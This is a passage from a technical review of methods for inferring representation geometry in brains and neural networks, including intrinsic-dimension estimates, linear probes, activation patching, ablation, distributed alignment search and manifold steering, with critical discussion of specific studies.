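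For a single circular variable, the population traces a loop with an intrinsic dimension of 1. Its principal components are sine and cosine waves, and narrow tuning curves need more of them. If σ is the width of the tuning curves as a fraction of the full circle, the number of components that contain 95% of the variance is

linear dimension ≈ 0.44 / σ

A width of 0.05 gives about 9 dimensions and a width of 0.01 gives about 44. With several variables, these numbers multiply. Neurons with broad tuning to eight variables have a linear dimension of more than 600,000, which is about 5.3 components per variable (5.3^8). De and Chaudhuri prove similar exponential growth for neurons that multiply their responses to separate variables, as when attention amplifies the response to a stimulus. This growth does not require narrow tuning curves.

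A linear probe can decode the variable very well from such a code, because the tuning curves serve the same function as the random features described earlier. But a researcher who counts principal components would greatly overestimate the number of variables.

These calculations assume an unlimited number of noiseless neurons. De and Chaudhuri offer several reasons why PCA nevertheless often finds a few dominant components in real recordings. Simple tasks may limit the dimension of the activity, and brain areas may use different codes. Motor cortex, for instance, may generate smooth patterns over time that need only a few directions.

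### Whether the mouse data are flat or curved

The power law in mouse visual cortex could therefore come from activity with a high intrinsic dimension or from a low-dimensional manifold that bends through many directions. Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, reanalysed data from one of the mice to test which. Their method compares the distances between points in a small neighbourhood with those expected in a flat space of D dimensions. A small enough piece of a curved manifold is nearly flat, so the method should find the intrinsic dimension. It discards neighbourhoods that still look curved or fit poorly, and reports the most common value of D among the rest.

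The first test of the new method used artificial networks trained on 20 simple tasks modelled on animal experiments. In one task, the network had to respond in the direction of a stimulus as soon as it appeared. The network's activity formed a bent cone that can be described by two numbers, the response angle and the time since the trial began. The new method gave an estimate of 2.35 dimensions, while a standard linear method gave 7.

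The mouse data looked very different. In two recordings with 2,800 images, about 1,200 principal components accounted for 95% of the variance, and the participation ratio was around 140. The new estimates of intrinsic dimension were 215 and 189, although the figure in the paper's summary is about 150. Fadanni and colleagues found no significant curvature and concluded that the responses form a nearly flat, high-dimensional manifold, as Stringer and colleagues had suggested.

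This counts against a gently curved low-dimensional manifold, but a finely bent one is harder to rule out. If the images varied along eight dimensions, 2,800 images would sample each one at fewer than three points. With narrow tuning curves, even neighbouring images could then produce almost perpendicular responses, as widely spaced points on the 20-frequency loop do, and the manifold would look flat and high-dimensional. The estimate of 12 for a set of 32 simple gratings (striped patterns) is consistent with this concern, because a few numbers can describe such stimuli.

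### Learning to move a cursor

The evidence for low-dimensional structure is stronger in the motor cortex, where researchers have tested whether it limits what animals can learn. In a brain-computer interface, a decoder turns recorded neural activity into cursor movement. *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties* (2019) explains that because the recorded neurons are the decoder's only input, experimenters know exactly how activity moves the cursor and can change this mapping.

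In 2014 Patrick Sadtler and colleagues had monkeys control a cursor through a decoder that translated their neural activity into movement. They first found the subspace that contained most of the neurons' shared variation, then tested two kinds of change to the decoder. One kind kept that subspace but altered how positions in it moved the cursor, so the monkeys could succeed by using familiar activity patterns in new ways. The other kind made the decoder read directions outside the subspace, which required unfamiliar patterns. The monkeys learned the first kind more easily.

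The subspace predicted which new skills would be easy to learn, so it is more than a convenient summary of the data. The researchers called it a manifold, but it was flat, so the experiment supports the subspace account and did not test for curvature. The experiment also does not show that patterns outside the subspace are impossible, only that they are hard to learn.

*Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* (2026) found a similar contrast in a model network trained to reach eight targets. The network made larger errors when the decoder changed to directions outside the subspace than when it changed within it. The same contrast appeared when nothing in the model confined activity to the subspace, so it does not by itself establish that a fixed constraint exists.

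### Few neurons, simple tasks and unknown readers

The number of recorded neurons and the number of conditions both limit the linear dimension of a recording. If a monkey reaches towards eight targets, for example, the average responses at any one moment span at most seven dimensions. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* (2021) warns that low-dimensional activity may simply reflect low-dimensional experiments. A few principal components could be enough to describe neural activity during a reaching task, even if describing the same neurons' activity in everyday life would take many more.

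Larger recordings have not removed the sampling problem. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* (2026) analysed 17,631 to 21,469 neurons in each of five mice that viewed gratings tilted between 43 and 47 degrees. The information distinguishing tilts above 45 degrees from those below grew with the number of neurons included, with no sign of levelling off. A probe's accuracy on a few hundred cells is therefore a poor guide to how much information the whole population contains.

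The mice in that study viewed the gratings passively, so the decoder's success does not show that they used the difference. Recordings during a task have a related limitation. In *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (2026), linear readouts of position and velocity from rats' prefrontal cortex and hippocampus improved as the animals learned a maze. Readout error accounted for about half of the variation in performance between sessions. But practice could improve both the readouts and the performance even if the rats did not rely on the directions the decoder read. Testing whether they did would require intervening on the activity itself, which is much easier in an artificial network.

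## Where patching and ablation locate information

In an artificial network, a researcher can overwrite any activation vector and let the rest of the computation run. It is harder to tell what a change in the output reveals about the activation, and in particular whether it reveals anything about geometry.

### What copying a whole activation vector shows

Whole-state patching copies a full activation vector from one run into another, as in the earlier example with the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. If the answer changes, the difference between the two activations at that place is enough to change it.

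Repeating this across layers and positions maps where the patch works. It usually works at the landmark's name in early layers and at the last word in late layers, because attention has moved the information there. The architecture determines the two ends of this map, so the informative result is where the switch happens between them. Before the first layer, the prompts differ only in the landmark's tokens, so restoring all of them makes the runs identical. After the last layer, only the final position affects the next word.

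Patching can't locate a variable that has the same value in both runs. If both prompts ask for a city, for example, patching between them can't reveal how the model represents that the answer should be a city, however much the model depends on this.

The map also contains no information about geometry. If someone scrambled the activations at one layer with any invertible function and built the inverse into the start of the next layer, every whole-state patch at that layer would give the same result, because the patch copies the entire vector. The recovery score therefore doesn't depend on whether a variable lies along a line, a circle or a tangle.

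### Restoring and corrupting

When an output needs both components A and B, corrupting A breaks the output, but restoring A alone does not repair it. When either component is enough, restoring A alone repairs the output, but corrupting A alone does not break it.

| What the output needs | Restoring A in a corrupted run | Corrupting A in a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| A only | Restores the answer | Breaks the answer |
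| Both A and B | No effect | Breaks the answer |
| Either A or B | Restores the answer | No effect |

If a network stores a second copy of a variable, ablating the first copy has no effect even if the network normally uses it. An ablation that has no effect is therefore evidence that the network can work without a component, which is weaker than evidence that the network doesn't use it.

### Copying part of an activation vector

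To ask about directions, researchers patch only the part of the activation that lies in a chosen subspace. Let U be a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. Then UUᵀ projects any vector onto it, and

patched activation = base + UUᵀ(source − base)

where "base" is the activation in the run under study and "source" is the one from the other run. The patch replaces the base's coordinates inside the subspace and leaves all others alone. Ablating the subspace uses the same projection but subtracts UUᵀ × base, which sets the coordinates to zero.

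Subspace patching can separate variables that whole-state patching moves together. For example, the base prompt might be "Two days from Monday is" and the source prompt "Five days from Thursday is". Copying the whole activation from source to base, at the last word in a late layer, should give the source's answer, Tuesday. If a subspace contains only the starting day, copying just that subspace should give Saturday, two days after Thursday. Neither prompt alone has this answer, so getting it is good evidence that the subspace carries the starting day.

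Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2024, finds such a subspace by training. The researcher fixes a layer, a position and a number of dimensions k, and starts from arbitrary directions U. For each pair of prompts, the method patches the subspace and compares the model's output with the answer that would be correct if only the chosen variable had changed. It then adjusts U to reduce the error, without changing the model. The researcher tests the resulting subspace on new pairs of prompts.

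A probe learns to predict a variable, whereas DAS learns to change what the model does with it. DAS finds a flat subspace, and every component it copies comes from a real prompt, so, like the swaps in Haiku, it can't test a curve inside the subspace. A trained subspace can also change the output through a route the network doesn't normally use.

The two methods can easily find different directions. Suppose a variable z is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the activation vector has two noisy copies of it:

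activation = (z + noise of size 0.01, z + noise of size 0.3)

where the sizes are standard deviations. The best linear probe puts 99.9% of its weight on the first copy because it is cleaner, and its R² is 0.9999. But suppose the next layer uses only the sign of the second copy, which is right 99.96% of the time. Ablating the probe's direction then changes almost nothing, while ablating the second coordinate destroys the answer. The two directions are almost exactly perpendicular, yet both carry z. After the first ablation, a new probe can still recover z from the second copy with an R² of 0.92.

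### Matching brackets

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) compared probes, ablation and patching on a task with a known solution. They trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). Each closing bracket must match the most recently opened bracket that is still open, called the top of the stack. The models had two layers with one attention head each and activation vectors of up to 64 dimensions. In the basic task, with 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep, the models chose the right closing bracket for 98% to 100% of pairs at least ten positions apart.

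The researchers studied three variables: the identity of the top bracket, the depth (how many brackets are open), and the distance between two brackets in the tree formed by the nesting. A linear classifier identified the top bracket perfectly. Depth was moderately decodable, with an R² of 0.44 in the basic 64-dimensional model and 0.71 to 0.89 in four models trained on harder versions. The distance probe's predictions correlated with the true distances at 0.35, but its R² was −0.17, so it was less accurate than always guessing the mean.

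Ablating the depth directions did not affect accuracy in the harder models. The distance experiment removed subspaces of increasing size from the basic model and compared them with random subspaces.

| Dimensions removed | Accuracy lost, distance subspace | Accuracy lost, random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 points | 19.7 points |
| 4 | 0.6 | 30.1 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 48.5 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 62.5 |
| 32 | 45.8 | 75.1 |

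The directions that the distance probe reads affect the output less than random directions do. Removing two random dimensions causes large losses only in small models, because two dimensions are 3% of a 64-dimensional space but only 0.05% of a 4,096-dimensional one.

Blocking a single attention link had a much larger effect. In the harder models, the second-layer head puts at least 98% of its attention on the matching opening bracket when the model chooses a closing bracket. Blocking that link lowered accuracy by 0.967 on average, from nearly 1 to nearly 0, while blocking a random link lowered it by 0.014.

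For the patching test, Sharma and colleagues changed the type of one opening bracket and kept the cases in which the model then chose the wrong closing bracket. They restored clean activations at the position where the model makes this choice. Recovery was 0 at every stage before the second layer's attention and 1 at every stage after it. The 1s were inevitable, as they point out, because once the state after the last attention step is clean, everything computed from it is clean too. Only the zeros are informative, and they show that the first layer had not yet brought the bracket's type to that position.

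This patching test shows that the second layer's attention fetches the type of the opening bracket, which agrees with the result of blocking the link. The test gives no information about depth or distance, because changing a bracket's type leaves both the same in the clean and corrupted runs.

The evidence that the model doesn't use depth and distance is weaker. The accuracy score measures only the choice of bracket type, which the top bracket determines. Depth could still help with other predictions, such as predicting that a string at its maximum depth must close a bracket next. Also, the probes read the output of the final layer, after the attention step. If the ablations were done there too, they could test only whether the output stage uses these directions.

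In the appendix, the researchers also removed the direction that the probe for the top bracket had found, which had much less effect than blocking the link. They conclude that the model uses the top bracket in its attention pattern and not in the residual stream. But attention writes its result into the residual stream, and the model computes its output from that stream alone. The bracket's type must therefore be somewhere in that vector, and the ablation evidently failed to remove most of it. A similar ablation could have failed to remove depth or distance too.

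The probed directions seem to affect the attention step. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probe's directions from the query and key vectors, attention to the correct bracket fell by 0.78 with 8 dimensions removed and by 0.89 with 32. They infer that the attention mechanism probably uses the decodable geometry. They report no comparison with random subspaces for this test. That comparison matters because removing just eight random directions from the residual stream was very damaging.

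They found a similar pattern in small models trained on template sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject. Blocking the link from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of four models. The fourth model also passed some of the information through the first layer, so its accuracy collapsed only when both links were blocked. That model is an example of the either-or case from the table above, and it shows that a single ablation can mislead even in a two-layer network.

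### Calendar dates and a subspace trained to do damage

In *When and How Long?*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) studied larger models and found an even sharper contrast between a probe and a causal intervention. They asked the models questions such as how many days lie between 15 March and 22 June, and Gemma 2 2B answered 42% of them correctly. At its second layer, a linear probe for the sine and cosine of the date's position in the year reached an R² of 0.981, but ablating the probe subspace lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points.

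They then trained a four-dimensional subspace at the same layer, and ablating it reduced accuracy from 42% to 0%. Accuracy also fell in three other models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, from 44% or 51% to at most 6%. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating random four-dimensional subspaces reduced accuracy by 0.04 points on average.

Fadnavis and colleagues call their method DAS, but unlike the method described above, it never swaps the values of two dates. It looks for the subspace whose removal most damages the answers. They describe the training as minimising the model's error in the main text, but as "ablation-maximising" in the supplement. Only the second description fits the negative final losses in the supplement, since this kind of error can't be negative. The fall to 0% therefore shows how much harm removing four well-chosen directions can do, but does not by itself show that those directions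 carry the date.

Some details suggest that the ablation may damage more than the date calculation. After the ablation, none of the answers began with a number the researchers' program could read, so the model had stopped giving durations at all instead of giving wrong ones. The ablation sets the coordinates to zero, which removes any constant component along with whatever varies from date to date. The sparse dictionary features most closely aligned with the trained subspace at this layer respond to forms of "to be", which the authors interpret as part of the phrasing of a duration question.

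Other details support a link to the calendar. The trained directions lie closest to the embeddings of "January", "February" and "March", and they match a sinusoidal code for the month with a reported R² of 0.88. Ablating them did not change accuracy on simple addition and counting, but lowered it by 10 points on questions about how many items remain after some are removed, which also require finding a difference. These results are evidence against general damage to the model, but they don't rule out damage to the way it handles this form of question.

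Random subspaces are a weak comparison here because a random subspace contains only 0.17% of the activation's squared length at this layer, while the trained subspace of the same size contains about 4.6%. The first four principal components are a stricter control, and they were not trained to do damage. Removing them caused a drop of 18.5 points, nearly half the drop from removing the trained subspace.

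The study measures the mismatch between probe and intervention by the average angle between their subspaces. For two-dimensional subspaces, this angle was 88.3 degrees, the same as for random subspaces in 2,304 dimensions. But the principal components are also nearly perpendicular to the intervention's subspace, at 86.7 degrees, and removing them does considerable harm. A large angle to the most damaging subspace therefore does not show that a set of directions is harmless, so the direct evidence about the probe is the 0.6-point loss.

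The date circle exists only in a particular projection of the activations. Fadnavis and colleagues looked for a loop with persistent homology, which measures how long a hole in a cloud of points survives as one joins points over increasing distances. In the full activation space, the loop was no clearer than in shuffled data. After they projected the points onto the probe subspace, it was 36 times clearer. A loop there is nearly guaranteed, because a probe that accurately predicts the sine and cosine of the date will arrange the dates in a circle. Ablating the circle changes almost nothing, so the model can do without it even though the shape is real and the probe decodes the date.

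The model clearly needs the date for these questions, so this result doesn't show that the model ignores it. The activations may contain further copies of the date, as in the example with two noisy copies, or the date may lie on a loop with many frequencies. On the 20-frequency loop, removing the first sine and cosine leaves 38 coordinates, from which a nonlinear layer could still compute the angle. INLP and LEACE, two methods for erasing linearly decodable information, didn't reduce accuracy either. On such a loop, erasing a linear code for the sine and cosine would leave the higher frequencies intact.

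In Pythia 1.4B, the same kind of probe had an R² of 0.956 before training and 0.998 at the end. The high score before training adds to the doubts about what the probe measures, because it is another case in which random features are enough for a linear readout. The signs of a date-specific mechanism appeared only during training.

One of these signs is a set of 24 attention heads in Gemma 2 2B that respond most strongly to dates about one or two months apart. Removing any one of them had no effect, but removing the ten strongest together lowered performance by 17.2 points, as expected if the heads can substitute for each other. A fast approximation to patching ranked the heads in an almost unrelated order (rank correlation 0.035). Its top 60 heads still included 58% of the 24, about twice as many as chance would give, so the two methods agree only loosely on where the model compares dates.

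On single-digit addition and displacements along a number line, ablating the probe subspace again did no harm, while ablating the trained subspace did. For addition, the probe was perfect, but ablating its subspace did not lower accuracy, whereas ablating the trained subspace lowered it by 68 points. For displacements, ablating the probe subspace raised accuracy by 6 points, and ablating the trained subspace lowered it by 20.

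### Sharper circles and helices

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tried to improve a decodable structure rather than remove one, as both studies above did. They gave Llama-3.1-8B the month questions that Feucht and colleagues had studied, with offsets of up to 95 months. The model was always right when the starting month's number (January is 1) plus the offset was at most 12, but it answered only 36.3% of all 1,074 questions correctly.

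The model represents the two inputs on several circles. For example, numbers that share a last digit fall at the same point on a circle with period 10. The circles are blurry in the original model. The researchers trained a small set of additional weights by rewarding correct answers for sums up to 24. Accuracy on all the questions rose to 71.9%, and the circles became sharper.

They then trained a second set of weights without using the answers, rewarding the model only for moving the centroids in layer 18 towards evenly spaced points on the circles. This raised accuracy to 73.3%, which at first sight is strong evidence that the model uses the circles.

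For each question, the researchers patched the sharpened circles from a fine-tuned model into the original model, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. Copying all eight planes, which span 14 dimensions, raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. A random subspace of the same size did no better. When they instead copied the 16 directions in which the two models' activations differed most, they recovered most of the improvement from fine-tuning.

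Training towards circles therefore improves the answers by changing something outside the circles. This is probably because the added weights sit in an earlier layer, where a change that sharpens the circles also changes other directions that later layers use. The 16 successful directions come from comparing the two models, so they show that much of the useful change fits into a small subspace, but not what shape that change has.

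The original model already has the circles and the patch only made them cleaner, so this result concerns the improvement, not the original computation. Testing whether the model needs the circles would require removing them or swapping their values between questions. The earlier swaps of arithmetic sums and digits in language models are closer to such a test.

Todd and colleagues ran both tests on line breaking, measuring error as the number of characters by which the model misses the correct place to break. Ablating the three principal components at layer 5 that contain the model's helix-like curve of character counts sharply increased this error, while ablating random three-dimensional subspaces had little effect. But patching a sharpened helix from either fine-tuned model into the original reduced the average error only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters.

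| Model | Fit to an ideal helix (R²) | Average line-breaking error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 13.5 characters |
| Trained on correct line breaks | 0.73 | 4.6 |
| Trained on the helix only | 0.93 | 7.3 |

The model with the cleanest helix is not the most accurate. Ablation shows that the model depends on the subspace containing the curve, while patching shows that making the curve cleaner within that subspace is not enough to correct the model's errors. These results are compatible because a component can be necessary even when something else limits performance.

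### Steering along a curve

To test a curve directly, researchers move an activation along it, compare it with a straight path between the same endpoints, and look at the outputs along the way. Let a and b be the centroids for two values, and let s be the function that turns a position on the curve into an activation vector. The two paths, for t from 0 to 1, are

straight path = (1 − t) × a + t × b

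curved path = s((1 − t) × position of a + t × position of b)

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* applies this to weekdays, months, letters and ages in Llama 3.1 8B. The activations come from layer 28 of 32, and each centroid is the average activation over questions with the same correct answer. The team reduced the activations to 64 principal components and fitted smooth curves through the centroids. They also fitted curves through the model's average output probabilities for each answer, then compared distances in the two spaces.

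| Task | Correlation with output distance, along the curve | Correlation with output distance, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Steering from Monday to Thursday along the curve moved the model's probability through Tuesday and Wednesday in order. Steering along the straight path made probability jump between non-adjacent days, and near the midpoint unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day.

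This shows that a straight line between two distant days misses the days in between, but it distinguishes the subspace and manifold accounts less well than it appears to. In the simplest subspace account, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is also a mixture of just those two days, so probability would jump in the same way. The curved path passes through Tuesday because the researchers drew it through Tuesday's centroid. A path of straight segments from each day to the next would also pass through that centroid, and comparing this path with the smooth curve would isolate the effect of the curvature.

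The reverse experiment is better evidence for the curve. The team started from a natural sequence of outputs, searched for activations that would produce it, and found paths that follow the bend of the activation curve. Many activations could in principle give the same output, so the setup did less to predetermine this result.

The choice of layer may also explain an apparent conflict with Gupta and colleagues, who interpret the weekday ring in the same model as seven separate states. They moved an early activation, and the many layers after it can pull an intermediate point towards the nearest day. Only a few layers remain after layer 28, so a gradual change in the activation there is more likely to produce a gradual change in the output. The curve could be seven separate states early in the network and closer to a continuous scale near the end.

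*The Shape of Beliefs* tests a continuous quantity. Llama-3.2-1B was given long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution and predicted the next number with roughly the right mean and standard deviation. The researchers then steered its final-layer activations from a mean of 300 towards a mean of 700, with a standard deviation of 100 at both ends. Steering along a straight path made the output's standard deviation much larger by the time its mean reached 500, while steering along a curved path kept it closer to 100.

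For an exact normal distribution, the straight path should have worked. Apart from terms that cancel when the model turns logits into probabilities, the logit of a number x is

logit of x = μx/σ² − x²/(2σ²)

This is linear in the mean μ. Averaging the logits for means of 300 and 700 gives exactly the logits for a mean of 500, with the same σ. The mathematics of the task therefore does not require the curve found in the model, and the straight path must fail because the model departs from this ideal. The model may assign the wrong tiny probabilities to numbers far from the mean, or the rescaling of the activation just before the output may interfere.

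The model also produces wide spreads without steering. When the numbers in the prompt suddenly switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, its predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. The model therefore leaves the curve of constant spread when the evidence changes. Steering along that curve produces outputs typical of a settled belief rather than one that is changing.

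A third method separates the direction that reads a variable from the direction that stores it, which the ablations of probe subspaces did not do. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* models an activation as

activation = u₁ × f₁(value) + u₂ × f₂(value) + … + everything else

where each f is a smooth function of the value and each u is a direction. In the first step, the method looks for functions that a linear probe can predict well, and it learns the functions and the probe weights together. In the second step, it discards the probe weights and uses regression to find the directions u along which the activations actually change. These directions and functions together trace the curve.

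The paper applies this to 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, using Llama 2-7b. Several functions of the release year were linearly decodable, some more accurately than the year itself, and combinations of the leading five roughly separated the decades. Adding vectors that trace the fitted curve moved the model's completions towards chosen release years. This is causal evidence for the stored directions, but showing that the curve's bend matters would require a comparison with a straight path between the same years.

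The calendar study ablated the directions that its probe reads. Applying this two-step method to the same dates and ablating the stored directions instead would test whether the model can work without the date's curve, or only without the directions the probe reads.

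## When patching misleads

A patch can change a model's answer by activating a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, so the change does not show that the model normally reaches its answer that way. Subspace patches are prone to this because they combine parts of two activation vectors, and the network may never produce that combination by itself.

### A direction that works by accident

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, gave the standard example. A small network copies a number x from its input to its output through three hidden coordinates:

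hidden activation = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The third coordinate carries x to the output. The first also tracks x but does not affect the output. The second is always 0, but changing it would strongly affect the output.

Suppose x is +1 in the source run and −1 in the base run, and a researcher patches along the direction (1, 1)/√2 in the plane of the first two coordinates. The source is at (1, 0) in this plane and the base is at (−1, 0), so their positions along the direction differ by √2. Patching therefore adds √2 times the direction to the base, which gives (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, and the output is 2 × 1 − 1 = +1, the same as if the researcher had changed x itself.

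| What the patch copies | Hidden activation afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| First coordinate | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| First and second coordinates | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1, −1) | +1 |
| Third coordinate | (−1, 0, 1) | +1 |

Copying one direction inside the plane changes the answer, even though copying the whole plane does not. The direction combines the two coordinates, so copying along it turns a difference in the first into a change in the second. DAS searches for directions that produce the right answer when copied, so it could return this direction as easily as the third coordinate.

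Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in many of a transformer's MLP layers. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP computes 3,072 hidden numbers and then reduces them to 768, so at least 2,304 hidden dimensions have no effect on its output. These dimensions can contain a decodable copy of a variable from the residual stream, much as random features do. Other hidden directions affect the output but barely change when the variable does. A trained search can combine a direction of each kind, and it did so even after the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices.

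### Name order in GPT-2

The researchers found a real case in a task that uses sentences with two names. In one example, Mary and John visit a shop, and John then hands someone a drink. The model has to name the recipient, who is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how GPT-2 Small does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use that signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 contributes almost nothing.

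Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for name order in that MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured how much patching along each direction reduced the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. A 100% reduction means the difference is gone on average. Above 100%, the wrong name tends to have the higher logit, as intended.

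| What the patch copies | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation vector | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect of patching the direction depends on a part of it that cannot influence the output by itself, and copying the whole vector slightly strengthens the right answer. The residual-stream direction has neither problem. Later components together read every direction of the residual stream, so "ignored" in the residual-stream column means ignored by the three heads that mainly use the name-order signal.

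The researchers advise searching in bottlenecks such as the residual stream. Everything that earlier layers compute at a position has to pass through it, so no signal can go around the patch. A signal can easily go around an MLP, because the residual stream carries the same information past it.

### What the two sides disagree about

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues, who had developed DAS, reproduced the main pattern. Their patches produced the intended name in about 70% of cases in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Since GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right, they regard 4% as a failure to find anything. They also note that a logit measure can reach 50% with no change in behaviour, for example when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025.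 Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit measure because several components often share a signal, and three components that each shift the logit difference by half would together change the answer.

Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the ignored part is a bad test, because it rejects even the third coordinate of the toy network. The output depends only on the component along (0, 2, 1), and the part of the third coordinate along that direction gives just 20% of the original effect. But their calculation doesn't rescale this part to length 1, as patching along a direction requires. Rescaling restores the full effect, both for the third coordinate and for the misleading direction, which keeps 40% of its effect without rescaling. A network with a single output depends on only one direction, so removing the ignored part turns both candidates into that direction and the test can't separate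 them. The test can be more informative in GPT-2, whose MLP output has 768 dimensions.

The deeper disagreement is about what a successful patch should explain. Wu and colleagues think these directions reveal something about distributed representations. Activations vary in many ways, and there is no reason they would not also vary along directions that the next layer ignores. On this view, the MLP might contain two representations of name order that cancel. The toy network can be described the same way, because the direction (1, 1)/√2 contributes +x to the output and (1, −1)/√2 contributes −x, which cancel.

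Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is mathematically possible and that rotating the toy network's hidden layer would make the misleading direction look like the natural one. They find it implausible for real models because it would mean that nearly every MLP between two communicating heads contains a perfectly cancelling pair. They assume here that components such as MLPs and heads are meaningful units.

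Both groups therefore agree that the patch works and largely agree on how. They disagree on whether a direction must carry the variable's effect in ordinary runs to count as representing it. Inferring the geometry of a stored variable requires this stricter standard, because a one-dimensional patch can work even where the network does not use the variable.

### Activations that no input produces

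The patched point (0, 1) is impossible in ordinary runs of the toy network, because the second coordinate is always 0. Partial patches can produce impossible points whenever the coordinates depend on each other, and on a curve they nearly always do. For example, the points at 0 and 90 degrees on a flat circle of radius 1 are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 radii from the centre. The result stays on the circle only if the two first coordinates have the same absolute value.

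*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that copying coordinates between enough pairs of points will produce some points outside the original set, unless that set is a box aligned with the coordinates.

Copying a complete circle can cause the same problem when the circle is part of a longer code. Suppose a researcher using the 20-frequency loop copies the first sine and cosine from 1 January into the vector for a date half a year later. The other 38 coordinates still encode the July date. The patched vector has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the July vector and 0.1 with the January vector, and no date produces it. If the model still answered as if the date were in July, this would not show that it ignores the loop.

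Grant and colleagues compared natural activations with those produced by three common methods: adding the difference between two class means, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a variant of DAS. All three shifted the distribution of activations by more than two natural samples differ from each other.

A shift of this kind is harmless if it doesn't affect later computation. Suppose a layer uses only the sign of a coordinate, which is usually 3 when another variable is high and 1 when that variable is low. Switching the coordinate between 1 and 3 while holding the other variable fixed creates an unfamiliar combination, but it can't affect the layer's output because both values are positive. Whether the shift matters still depends on the claim, because a change that doesn't alter a layer's total output can alter individual terms within it.

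The harmful case is a patch that activates a unit which natural inputs leave silent. Grant and colleagues built a network that assigns an activation (a, b, c, d) to class A if the sum of three units is above zero, and otherwise to class B:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(b − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(a + b − c − d)

The intervention adds the mean of class A minus the mean of class B, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

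| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First natural B after the intervention: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Mean of natural A: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |

The intervention turns the first B into an A, but only through unit 3, which no natural input activates. Someone who looked only at the output would think the mean difference had reproduced what makes an activation an A.

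To confirm that the unnatural activation caused the effect, Grant and colleagues moved it to the nearest mixture of natural A activations, and the effect disappeared. But that mixture is the mean of class A, shown in the last row of the table, and the network assigns even this mean to class B. A mixture of natural activations can be as unnatural as a patched one, just as the midpoint between two points on a circle lies off the circle. Experiments that insert centroids can therefore mislead in the same way.

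Some side effects appear only in certain contexts. In an extended version of the network, the output for the patched activation switches to a third class, C, once another input exceeds 0.75. For natural activations of class A, that threshold is at least 1.25. A researcher who tested only low values of that input would consider the patch safe.

To reduce these shifts, Grant and colleagues add a term to the DAS training loss that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving this term a small weight reduced the shift without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training on a version of the term alone lowered the measured distance from natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% either way. The resulting subspaces also worked better on classes outside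 the training set. Grant and colleagues caution that silent units can still become active when the shift is smaller. The average is also a poor target if the natural activations curve around it.

Another approach is to partition the representation space into subspaces whose contents vary independently, so that parts from different inputs can be combined freely. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) searches for such a partition without specifying any variable in advance and merges subspaces that remain strongly dependent. This method should avoid the misleading direction in the toy network, because the position along (1, 1)/√2 determines the position along (1, −1)/√2. It should also keep both coordinates of a circle in one subspace. But for a loop that fills forty dimensions, an independent subspace would have to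 include all forty.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

DAS searches only for linear subspaces, so it could miss a variable that a network stores in a curved or tangled form. A natural remedy is to map the activation vector to new coordinates with an invertible nonlinear function, swap some of those coordinates between two runs, and map the result back. If the network then behaves as a proposed algorithm would after the corresponding swap, the researcher concludes that the network implements the algorithm.

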